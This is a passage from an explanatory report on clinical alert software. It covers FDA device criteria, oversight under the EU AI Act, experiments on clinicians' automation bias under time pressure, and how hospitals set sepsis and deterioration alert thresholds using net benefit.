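The two digoxin tools differ in more than urgency. Digoxin is a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. A doctor who sees the low-potassium flag can usually hold the prescription for a few minutes and check the result, with little risk to the patient. The poisoning tool is for patients the drug may already have harmed. It also recommends a specific treatment, so it would have trouble meeting criterion 3 even if the doctor had plenty of time.

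The low-potassium flag is not automatically exempt, either. The FDA lists it among tools that meet the first three criteria, but to be exempt, it must also let the prescriber review its basis. Severely low potassium is urgent whether or not the doctor prescribes digoxin, but this flag is meant to prevent a prescribing error, and the prescriber usually has time to avoid one.

The FDA's reasoning is harder to explain for software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure, which it classifies as a device partly because the software supports time-critical decisions. The software may use heart rate, blood pressure and similar measurements taken once a day. A developer who collects data daily presumably does not expect a doctor to respond within minutes.

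At a town hall on March 11, 2026, Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director at FDA, said that an alert could be exempt if it met all four criteria, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA, 2026). The same applies to a risk score for intensive care patients, if it is not meant to drive time-critical decisions.

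Asked why the 24-hour cardiovascular score failed criterion 4, Deoras said the clinician would not have enough time to consider its basis. He added that not all software predicting harm within 24 hours fails the criterion. Cooley had read the guidance to mean that software is a device if its recommendations need a response within 24 hours, so Deoras's answer is less restrictive for developers than the firm expected.

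Deoras did not give an example of a 24-hour prediction that would pass. One might be a warning that a stable patient's kidney function may worsen by the next day. The doctor can review that warning properly if they have all afternoon to look at the patient's medicines and test results. A cardiac arrest predicted within 24 hours could come much sooner, so the length of the prediction period is a poor measure of how much time the doctor has for review.

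### Why accuracy and the alert threshold do not decide the matter

The exemption depends on what the software is intended to do. A sepsis alarm with a PPV of 67% and one with a PPV of 4% have the same legal status if they serve the same purpose. Under Criterion 4, developers are expected to describe how well their software performed in testing, but the software doesn't have to reach a minimum level of performance.

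The alert threshold also doesn't affect whether an alarm is a device. Suppose a hospital raises the threshold of its deterioration alarm so that a nurse gets three alerts a shift instead of thirty. The nurse can check each one much more carefully, but the alarm is still a device because it is for time-critical decisions. The FDA considers the time available for a type of decision, not how many other alerts the nurse has to handle.

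Marketing can change whether the FDA regulates a product, even when the calculation stays the same. Claims about time-critical use can bring FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The way the software functions can too. A company that sells a risk score for planning the next day's rounds has a better case for exemption than one that sells the same score as an emergency alarm. If nurses use the planning score as an alarm anyway, they will have no more time to check it than they would with the regulated product.

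### What device status requires, and which tools have authorization

A company that makes a device generally has to register it with the FDA, maintain a quality system and report serious injuries that the device may have caused. It may also need authorization before selling the device. Many alert tools go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If there is no suitable device for comparison, a device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process.

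A January 2025 FDA draft guidance proposed more detailed recommendations for devices that use AI. According to Ropes & Gray, the draft asks companies to describe their training and test data and to check the software's performance in different groups of patients. It also generally asks them to test the software on patients from different clinical sites. For some products, the FDA may also want to know whether clinicians perform better with the software than without it. For an urgent alert, this comparison could be more informative than the software's accuracy alone, because it reflects how clinicians use the output when they have little time.

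Clearance moves some of the checking from the bedside to the regulator, who can examine the software before any patient is in danger. This is sensible when clinicians cannot do the checking themselves, but the nurse still cannot tell from clearance whether a particular alert is right, and has no more time to review it.

Several sepsis and deterioration tools now have FDA authorization:

- The FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis, through the De Novo process in 2024. It calculates a risk score from blood tests and other patient data when a clinician already suspects infection.
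- Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor received 510(k) clearance in May 2026. It scans the records of hospital patients continuously and can raise an alert before anyone suspects sepsis.
- AgileMD's eCART, which predicts deterioration on hospital wards, received 510(k) clearance in 2024.
- CLEWICU, from CLEW Medical, received 510(k) clearance in 2021 for predicting dangerous instability in the circulation of intensive care patients.

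Bayesian Health (2026) says its product is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance. The technology came from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that created TREWS. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) calls the clearance an approval, but the FDA uses that word for a separate and generally more demanding process for high-risk devices.

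HealthDay also reports that hospitals, including the Cleveland Clinic, began using the tool in 2023, three years before its clearance. Bayesian Health says that continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight. The company has a commercial reason to draw attention to uncleared competitors, but hospitals did use its own monitor before it was cleared. In September 2026, the company announced that the monitor had qualified for an additional Medicare payment for new technology, which gives hospitals a financial reason to choose a cleared tool.

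Many hospitals also build their own software, as the Philadelphia team did with P-WIN. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has called for Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. He argues that regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

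### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It does not exempt software on the grounds that a clinician can review it. Under Article 14, the company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

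The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use of AI. An AI system that is a medical device is also high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a sepsis or deterioration alert will usually count as high-risk even if it isn't used for triage.

In the United States, a shortage of time can turn decision support into a regulated device, whereas in the EU the same alert is likely to be high-risk however much time there is. The EU provider must make oversight possible under the conditions in which staff will use the alert. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not set a minimum time for review. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone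 acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for emergency triage.

It may be easier to let staff override an alert than to give them enough time to decide whether they should. A nurse can dismiss an alert in one second, but the dismiss button provides very little oversight if the nurse cannot tell whether the alert is false.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In the meantime, manufacturers still have to comply with EU medical device law.

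## How time pressure changes the way people check automated advice

The FDA's rule on urgent software is based partly on the claim that people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time. In experiments that gave people the same kind of task with and without a time limit, those in a hurry usually relied more on the advice, but they didn't consistently accept more of its mistakes, and some relied on it less. Only one of the timed experiments described here involved medical staff using AI advice, and they worked at a screen with no patient to examine.

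### Telling automation bias from agreement

Suppose a sepsis alert fires for a patient who is short of breath because of heart failure. A doctor who follows this wrong advice and gives antibiotics makes what researchers call an error of commission. If the software misses another patient's sepsis and the nurse takes the lack of an alert as reassurance, that is an error of omission. Both errors are forms of automation bias. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert. A doctor who examines the patient, finds signs of infection and then gives antibiotics agrees with the alert but has made an independent decision.

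A hospital's records may show the same alert and antibiotic order whether or not the doctor checked anything. Experiments can separate some of these cases by asking people for a judgment before and after they see the advice.

| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice |
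| Wrong | Right | Right | Used the advice to correct a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreed, with or without a second look |

When someone was right from the start, as in the last row, the method can't show whether they checked the case again or just clicked through. It also can't detect omissions unless the tool sometimes gives no alert for a case that needs action. None of the timed experiments below included such cases, so they provide no evidence on whether hurried clinicians are more likely to miss patients the software did not flag.

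The same people can be prone to both following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infection diagnosis, scored these two errors separately for doctors and medical students. An automation bias score above 1 meant the AI was leading people to the wrong diagnosis. Students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. Students also scored highest for sticking with a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, at 1.1 compared with 0.68 for the most experienced doctors.

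### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The most direct clinical test is *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells. Pathologists make this estimate routinely because some genetic tests don't work reliably on samples with too few tumor cells. The participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made realistic mistakes on the rest.

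The researchers measured how far each person moved from their first estimate toward the AI's:

Reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

On the reliance scale, 0 means the person ignored the AI's estimate and 1 means they adopted it. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. For someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40%, the countdown would change the final answer from about 30% to 31%.

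The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. Participants abandoned a correct first judgment for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) under each condition.

The countdown may have made the resulting errors larger. In those 19 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 points with it. A count of errors can miss this kind of change. If the true figure is 20%, answers of 30% and 45% each count as one error because both are on the wrong side of the line. But the size of the errors varied widely within both groups, and the researchers reported the difference without a statistical test, so it could easily be due to chance.

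Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalyzed the same data to estimate how much weight people gave to the AI's number and to their own first estimate. Under a ten-second time limit, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, so they still trusted themselves slightly more than the software. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance was 0.06 lower in each successive experience band, such as 10–15 years compared with 5–10, a difference about the same size as the effect of the countdown.

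The participants did not seem to notice that they were relying on the AI more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to draw on the same experiment, gives their average confidence as 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

Relying on the AI also helped participants on the whole. When they worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with the countdown, so hurried participants who had the AI did better than unhurried ones who didn't. Some of that improvement could come from practice, since everyone worked alone first. People also often give a different estimate when they see the same image two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so it's hard to know how many of the 38 switches to a wrong answer would have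 happened anyway.

The 7% figure is a share of all assessments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right, so it is not the chance that a pathologist follows wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that measured the effect of wrong advice separately. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment did not compare hurried and unhurried readers, but it shows that automation bias can be severe without a countdown.

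### Larger experiments with the public

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked members of the public, recruited online, to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing the medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle, although they could keep working after it ran out. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that the participant also gave.

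In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the AI's advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who had worked against the timer kept working fast after it disappeared, so the untimed blocks were not a reliable comparison. If clinicians behave the same way, those who get used to clearing alerts quickly on busy shifts may keep doing so when they have plenty of time.

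The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to work for the full 20 minutes either with or without a timer. Some saw the advice immediately, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. People scored one point on a puzzle for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best. The table gives the average score as a percentage.

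| | Seconds per puzzle, untimed → timed | Score, untimed → timed | Overreliance, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | n/a |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came first, which is the clearest evidence here for the FDA's claim. The increase was smaller when people had to give their own answer first, but this added 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure. In an exploratory analysis, answering first seemed to help most for people who tended to overrely on the AI. It raised their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%.

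Some of the 18-point increase may come from people's own mistakes rather than reliance on the AI. People make more mistakes when they hurry, and sometimes they will reach the same wrong answer as the AI. A judgment made before seeing the advice would reveal this, but people who saw the advice immediately never gave one.

Relying more on a tool under pressure can also be sensible. The timer cut the average score by 15 points for people without the AI's advice, but by only three for people with it. Doctors' accuracy can fall sharply under time pressure too. *The PERFORM Study* compared language models with residents (doctors in specialist training) on obstetrics and gynecology cases. The residents, who had no AI advice, got 73% of the answers right without a time limit and 50% with one. Someone whose accuracy falls that far has good reason to rely more on a tool that is usually right, but relying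 more on one that is usually wrong is a problem.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) came closer to separating these effects by recording judgments before and after the advice. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

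Participants changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% after seeing them for ten. Hua and colleagues point out that there was more to change after two seconds, because the first answers were worse and disagreed with the system more often. Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of the system's errors that people accepted, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. On those trials, accuracy dropped by 44% of its initial level after a two-second view and by 31% after a ten-second view, a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted.

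People also rejected a lot of correct advice. With the system's help, their accuracy was between 78% and 80% at every viewing time, well below the 92.3% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

### When pressure lowers reliance

An earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues summarize, separately varied how much time people had before and after seeing the advice. Less time to look at a problem before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice. Less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced reliance. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, describes the research differently. It reports that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have only a short look at the problem beforehand, and that enough time afterward helps them avoid following the AI blindly.

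Other research is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

People in a hurry may settle for whichever answer takes the least extra work, which would explain many of these results. That answer is the AI's if it is on the screen from the start, and their own if they have already given one. No experiment here tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, time pressure could lead nurses to dismiss more correct alerts rather than accept more wrong ones, because closing a pop-up is often the easiest response when they are busy with another patient. When the software has already filled in an order and the doctor only has to sign, time pressure could instead lead doctors to accept more wrong advice.

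### Whether explanations help when seconds count

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician see why the software gave its advice and notice when the reasons are bad. The evidence that explanations do this is weak even without time pressure. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians worked through written patient cases with help from an AI model. When the model was biased, explanations did not prevent its errors from misleading them.

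Later results are mixed. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians saw predictions, with explanations, of whether patients would need to be hospitalized. They agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average and tended to agree even when it was wrong. The wrong predictions were mostly about patients who were hard to classify, so the clinicians may have had little other evidence to rely on. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments, describes one in which explanations helped experts, but not nonexperts, when the AI's recommendation had low certainty. In another study it describes, showing clinicians the software's level of certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when that level was high. A certainty score takes about a second to read, so it suits an urgent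 alert, but it may also discourage the clinician from checking further.

Longer explanations can take more time to read than clinicians give an alert. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read 20 words in five seconds. Inpatient staff at the health system described earlier spent roughly that long on a pop-up, on average. A 100-word explanation would take 25 seconds to read, not counting the time needed to compare it with the patient's record.

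None of the timed experiments above compared advice with and without an explanation. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment saw explanations on screen, including example images and markings on the cells the AI had detected. They still relied on the AI more when they had ten seconds, but there was no comparison group to show whether they would have done worse with the number alone. The alien puzzles came with a one-line explanation naming the symptom behind the recommendation, which participants could check against the rules. This kind of explanation is probably the most useful for an urgent alert. If a sepsis alert cites a blood pressure of 84/50, a nurse can repeat the measurement in a minute or two, whereas a ranking of the variables that most influenced a model gives the nurse much less to check.

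A short recommendation can also prompt doctors to think harder about the patient. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. The advice came from an existing AI model that had done well on past patients overall but worse on complex cases. Always following its single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

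When the recommendation was poor, these physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these adjusted choices were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away. One physician wrote that the AI made them spend more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But seeing the recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose that exact treatment. They did so in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was bad.

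Giving physicians more to consider did not help. Those who saw two or three suggested treatments made optimal choices 47.9% of the time, and those who saw a list of treatments to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. One physician called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Sivaraman and colleagues did not vary the time available, so their results don't show whether a single recommendation still helps under a deadline. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, well within even the nine-minute review window calculated earlier for septic shock. But they worked from a prepared case summary, while a doctor responding to an alert may have to find the same facts in the record and at the bedside.

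### From the screen to the bedside

Clinicians on a ward can examine the patient, which nobody in these experiments could do. A nurse can see in a few seconds that a patient is gray and confused, or sitting up and eating lunch, and neither fact may be in the software's data. The experiments prevented this kind of check. Hua and colleagues took the faces off the screen before participants saw the advice, so nobody could look again, and the pathologists had no clinical background on the patients. Automation bias may therefore be less common at the bedside than in the laboratory, at least when an examination can settle the question, but often it can't. A patient with early sepsis may look well, and a doctor who has just read the word "sepsis" may give too much weight to a slightly fast pulse.

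The pressure also differs. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel rushed because of the number of samples waiting, not because of a countdown on each one. Emergency staff also deal with interruptions, noise and several patients needing attention at once, and a mistake can kill someone. These conditions could make clinicians check more carefully or leave them less able to check. Evidence from emergency care is limited. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of decisions made before patients reach the hospital, found only three articles on time pressure. In one of them, nurses under pressure became more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones.

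The biggest obstacle to applying these results to alerts may be how often the advice is right. The facial recognition system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew it. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggested rating correct for the first ten mammograms to establish the system's credibility. People have good reason to trust a tool under those conditions, and the danger is that they will accept its advice when it is wrong. In Philadelphia, by contrast, only one P-WIN alert in 25 came before an emergency it was meant to predict. Nurses answering such alerts would soon learn that most are false, and a nurse in a hurry would probably be more tempted to dismiss a correct alert than to treat a healthy child.

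## How an alert threshold is chosen

A hospital can raise the alert threshold so that a larger share of alerts are correct, but the tool then misses more sick patients. The tool in the earlier 2,000-patient example had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold until sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 97%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
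|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 60 |
| False alerts | 190 | 57 |
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 40 |
| PPV | 30% | 51% |

At the higher threshold, staff check 117 patients instead of 270, and about half of those 117 are sick, but 20 more sick patients get no alert. The choice between the thresholds depends on the 153 alerts that the higher one removes, of which 20 were true and 133 false. Their PPV is only 13%, compared with an average of 30% for all alerts at the lower threshold, because the patients with the highest scores raise that average.

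The threshold also affects lead time. Suppose a patient's score climbs steadily from 10 at noon to 40 at 6 p.m., and a doctor would notice the problem without help at 5 p.m. A threshold of 20 produces an alert at 2 p.m., three hours before the doctor would have noticed, while a threshold of 30 produces one at 4 p.m., only an hour before. If reaching and checking the patient takes an hour, only the lower threshold speeds up treatment. But the doctor may find fewer signs of the problem at 2 p.m. than at 4 p.m.

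Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give figures for a real tool that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. Raising its threshold from 6% to 50% lowered sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised specificity from 61% to 90%. They complain that researchers often report a model's sensitivity without stating the threshold, which makes the number almost meaningless.

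### Weighing a false alert against a missed patient

The simplest rule, picking the threshold that produces the fewest errors, treats a missed case of sepsis as no worse than an unnecessary trip to the bedside. In the example, the lower threshold leads to 210 errors (20 missed patients and 190 false alerts) and the higher one to 97. Switching the tool off would lead to 100 errors, fewer than with the lower threshold, because the hospital would miss all 100 sick patients but send no false alerts.

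A better rule gives each kind of error its own weight. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alert and H the harm of acting on a false one, measured in the same units. For a patient whose risk of having the condition is r, the expected gain from acting is:

(r × B) − ((1 − r) × H)

The gain is positive when r is greater than H ÷ (H + B). Statisticians call this break-even risk the threshold probability, written p below. If the benefit of acting on a true alert is nine times the harm of acting on a false one, p is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the benefit is only four times the harm, p is 20%.

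In the ovarian tumor example, Wynants and colleagues estimate that 95 of every 100 women with an undetected cancer would die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15 of every 100 whose cancer doctors detect and treat, so B is 80. Surgery on a harmless tumor causes serious complications in about 5 of every 100 women, so H is 5. The break-even risk is 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%. A threshold of 31% minimized errors in the same data, but it would have missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 2% at the break-even threshold.

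H and B depend on what staff do in response to an alert. If a sepsis alert only sends a nurse to look at the patient, a false alert takes a few minutes of the nurse's time, and a threshold of a few percent may be reasonable. If the alert leads straight to antibiotics, a false alert exposes the patient to side effects, and the threshold should be higher. A hospital can use a lower threshold when somebody checks each alert before treatment. If staff start treating without checking, the hospital is using a threshold it chose for a much less harmful action.

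The benefit also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents one in ten heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented two in ten, a 5% risk would be enough. When an alert arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment, the benefit, B, is close to zero, so hardly any threshold would justify the interruption.

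The formula works only if the tool's output is a real probability. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten would not change its area under the curve, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk, and a doctor using a 10% threshold would wrongly take no action. Many alert tools produce a score from 0 to 100 that is not a probability. A hospital that wants to act at a 10% risk has to look at its own past patients and find the score at which about one in ten had the condition.

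### Net benefit

Hospitals usually have to choose between a few possible settings, and net benefit is a way to compare them. It subtracts the false alerts from the true ones after giving each false alert the weight implied by p:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. When p is 0.1, p/(1 − p) is one ninth, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. For the lower threshold in the example, this gives 0.04 − (0.095 ÷ 9), or 0.0294.

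| Break-even risk (p) | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0294 | 0.0268 |
| 0.2 | 0.0163 | 0.0229 |

A net benefit of 0.0294 is equivalent to finding about 59 sick patients among the 2,000 with no false alerts, compared with about 54 for the higher threshold. The lower threshold is therefore slightly better for a hospital that would accept nine false alerts to find one more sick patient. For a hospital that would accept only four, the higher threshold is clearly better, equivalent to finding 46 patients instead of 33. At a p of 0.1, alerting on everybody would have a net benefit of −0.056, much worse than having no tool and alerting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

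Hospitals seldom know H and B. Nobody has a reliable figure, for example, for how much a false sepsis alert harms the patient, the nurse who answers it and the other patients who wait. Wynants and colleagues agree that good data on costs are rare, and that figures from one place or time may not apply to another.

A hospital can compare thresholds without knowing H and B exactly by testing a range of values for p. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for the largest and smallest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. In the example, the two thresholds have equal net benefit when p is about 13%, which is also the PPV of the 153 alerts that separate them. Staff only have to decide whether they would check more than six or seven extra patients to find one more who is sick. If everyone's limit is well above that number, or everyone's is well below it,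 the uncertainty about H and B does not affect the choice.

Every threshold implicitly weighs false alerts against missed patients, even if nobody has worked out the ratio. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at a lower one, is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Asking people for their ratio helps less when reasonable answers fall on both sides of the point where the preferred option changes. If the emergency doctors would accept ten false alerts for each true one and the ward nurses only three, the calculation shows what they disagree about, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

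The range also has to be wide enough to include the thresholds clinicians would use. In *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, Rogers, Boussina and colleagues (2023) simulated sepsis alerts using Medicare payments from one San Diego health system. They assumed that missing a case of sepsis costs 17 to 27 times as much as a false alarm, which corresponds to a p of roughly 4% to 6%. That range would exclude clinicians who would act only at a 10% risk. For their main comparison, the researchers used a ratio of 20, taken from the scoring rules of a prediction contest, and they acknowledge that the cost of a false alarm is difficult to determine. Three of them hold equity in a company that develops predictive tools.

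### Judging a score that keeps changing

The 2,000-patient example gives each patient one score, but many tools recalculate the score throughout the stay. Epic, whose electronic record system many American hospitals use, sells a sepsis model that updates the score every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If each score had an independent 1% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, 62% of healthy patients would trigger at least one false alert within a day. The actual percentage is much lower because consecutive scores use mostly the same data, but each recalculation still adds a chance of a false alert.

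In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of counting matters. They examined 31,951 emergency department visits and hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. Epic's second sepsis model was running silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

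The researchers first gave each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. Then they judged the predictions one by one. Starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, and repeated this every hour.

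| | Per hospitalization | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts for each true alert | 6 | 24 |
| Area under the curve | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Counting by hospitalization leaves out some false alerts. If a patient triggered a false alert on Monday and developed sepsis on Thursday, the Monday alert did not count, because it came outside the eight-hour period. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

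The bias can go the other way. In the Berlin intensive care data, Do and colleagues also judged their model by each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records, which gave them more chances of a high score than patients whose records stopped at onset. When the researchers made the lengths comparable, the area under the curve rose by 0.08. A per-patient result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long each group was observed.

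The 4% figure also does not quite match what a nurse would experience, because it counts a patient whose score stayed above 25 for five hours several times, while most hospitals would mute the repeats. The figure also depends on how soon sepsis must begin for a prediction to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same product at the University of Michigan in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The PPV per prediction was 2% if sepsis had to begin within four hours and 13% if it could begin at any time during the stay. To estimate the workload, a hospital should count the alerts its staff would receive after muting. The per-alert PPV of 0.04 in Philadelphia is closer to this measure because it allowed for the 12-hour pause.

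Muting can also remove useful alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, its area under the curve fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. For example, if a patient develops sepsis at 9 p.m., an alert at noon counts as false because it came nine hours ahead. The software then stays silent until 8 p.m., which leaves at most an hour of warning. The result probably overstates the harm, since a nurse who checked the patient at noon might have kept a closer watch all afternoon. But it means a hospital should choose the threshold and the pause length together.

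### How hospitals set the number

The easiest approach is to use the vendor's threshold, and hospitals that share a threshold can compare their results. But the vendor does not know how common the condition is at a particular hospital or how many nurses are on duty. Vendors may supply test results to help hospitals choose. For its first sepsis model, Epic reported a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019). Saint Louis University Hospital used a tool to try out different thresholds and expected that 6% would suit its patients. It then began collecting data to check this, and tracked how often staff responded to alerts within 30 minutes.

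Fixed thresholds also tend to be round numbers, such as 25, which are easy to remember. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that patients who fall between the round number and the best threshold face extra risk. A round number helps when a nurse applies a rule from memory, but software can apply a threshold of 23 just as easily as one of 25.

Other hospitals start from a target sensitivity, as the Philadelphia team did when it set P-WIN to catch 80% of emergencies in older records. This makes sense when missing a patient is the main worry, and it limits missed patients if future patients resemble past ones, but it doesn't limit false alerts. At 80% sensitivity, Do and colleagues' model produced 0.25 alarms an hour for each American patient without sepsis and 0.55 for each patient in Berlin, so a hospital that copied the target could get twice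 the alarms it expected. In Rogers and colleagues' simulation, aiming for 80% sensitivity saved Medicare up to $3.9 billion a year, compared with $4.3 billion for a threshold that balanced the costs. The amounts depend on their assumptions, but an arbitrary target will generally do worse than one based on costs.

A hospital can instead start with the number of alerts its staff can handle and set the threshold to stay within that limit. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* uses data from 6,929 admissions to plot the share of emergencies that the P-WIN software caught against the number of alerts per patient-day at every threshold. A hospital can find its limit on one axis and read off the share of emergencies the software would catch. The paper also shows how the trade-off changes when the software makes predictions every hour, every two hours or every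 12 hours, with or without a pause after each alert.

The number of alerts a hospital plans for can be small. The threshold chosen for Kaiser Permanente's deterioration tool produced 2.8 alerts a day for every 100 patients, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, and specially trained nurses reviewed the patients remotely.

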